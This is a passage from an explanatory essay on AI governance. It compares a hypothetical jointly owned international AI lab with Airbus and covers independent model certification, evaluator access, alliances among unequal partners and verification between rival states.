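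Each owner would also want to know what the other was doing with the model. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a register of every programme that uses advanced AI. Governments could classify an entry's content but not its existence. France would then know that Germany had a military programme without learning its details. Airbus's security agreements have no equivalent, probably because a missile factory is much harder to use in secret than an AI model.

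### Who would certify the model

An airliner cannot carry paying passengers until a safety regulator has certified its design. European and American regulators certified the A380 in December 2006, two months after Airbus announced the third delay. The certification covered the aircraft's safety but not Airbus's ability to build it on time.

Certification still gave Airbus a safety check that was independent of its owners. France and Germany could trade assembly lines and top posts with each other, but neither could offer to skip a safety test in return for more jobs. Airbus also sold aircraft worldwide, so it had to satisfy foreign regulators who had no reason to protect a European company. A jointly owned AI lab would benefit from a similar check, since both owners would want a return on their money and might both prefer to release a model early.

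No regulator yet does quite this job for AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to obtain a certificate before release. Tan and colleagues leave the choice of regulator open, but suggest that each country could have a National AI Utility Commission, with independent safety audits paid for by a small charge on revenue. In the imaginary lab, each government would then own half the company and appoint one of its regulators. The two commissions might disagree, or each might be lenient with a lab that employed people in its own country.

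Private evaluators already examine some models, but the developers decide what the evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

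Aircraft regulators also review confidential designs without publishing them, so a check can be useful even if its details are secret. But an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell. The lab's owners could give evaluators similar power by writing a right of access and a right to delay a release into the founding treaty. The evaluators would be more independent if they included staff from countries that did not own the lab.

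Other differences are harder to remove. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations, while there is no agreed test that proves a general-purpose model is safe. An aircraft design changes slowly after certification, but a lab may update its model every few weeks. A model can also cause harm before the lab sells it, for instance if staff rely on it to write the lab's own security software. The evaluators would therefore need to check a model before the lab used it internally and again before it went on sale, and aircraft certification gives little guidance on how to do that.

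### Allies and strategic rivals

Airbus is useful evidence about France and Germany because they were its main owners and remain allies, but it does not show that they could share any technology they chose. AFP reported that they abandoned their joint fighter in 2026 because the companies could not agree. An AI lab would have customers outside government, as civil Airbus does, but both countries would want to understand the whole product, as they did with the fighter.

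The evidence is weaker for allies of very unequal strength. Belfield proposes a project led by the United States, with allied governments and private companies as partners, and considers the F-35 fighter programme a closer model. The countries that helped pay for the F-35 fall into three tiers that reflect how much they contributed, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. He thinks equal votes or consensus would risk deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects the American government to decide and the others mostly to be consulted.

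Allies would still have some influence, because they could withdraw. Some are home to companies that dominate parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Forethought's plan would also give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, and neither project would have parity between its members.

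Airbus is a much weaker guide to a lab run by strategic rivals such as the United States and China, because its main owners did not expect to fight one another. It came closest to having a rival as an owner in 2006, when a Russian state bank bought 5 per cent of EADS, but those shares gave Russia no part in the pact that controlled the company.

If rival countries ran the lab, every part of it would be more dangerous. An engineer who moved between sites could be a spy. A country with a better secret project at home might benefit from a nine-month dispute over leadership. A departing government would take a military advantage with it, and the other side would have little reason to trust its promise not to use its copy. Even a shared evaluation team would learn where the other side's systems were weak.

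Belfield concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals have cooperated on the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project, but he argues that these had no significant military use. Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, so it does not propose this. It would encourage China to join later. Partly to make that easier, it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group.

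One argument for trying anyway is that if two rivals built their most advanced AI together, neither would have to fear that the other was about to gain a decisive lead. This would work only if both gave up secret projects and each could verify that the other had done so. If they could verify that, they might not need to share a lab.

Belfield therefore prefers inspections for countries outside the alliance. An international agency would check whether a country regulated advanced AI properly, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. He also describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it. Each government could then veto the other's largest training runs without having to share its researchers, data or models.
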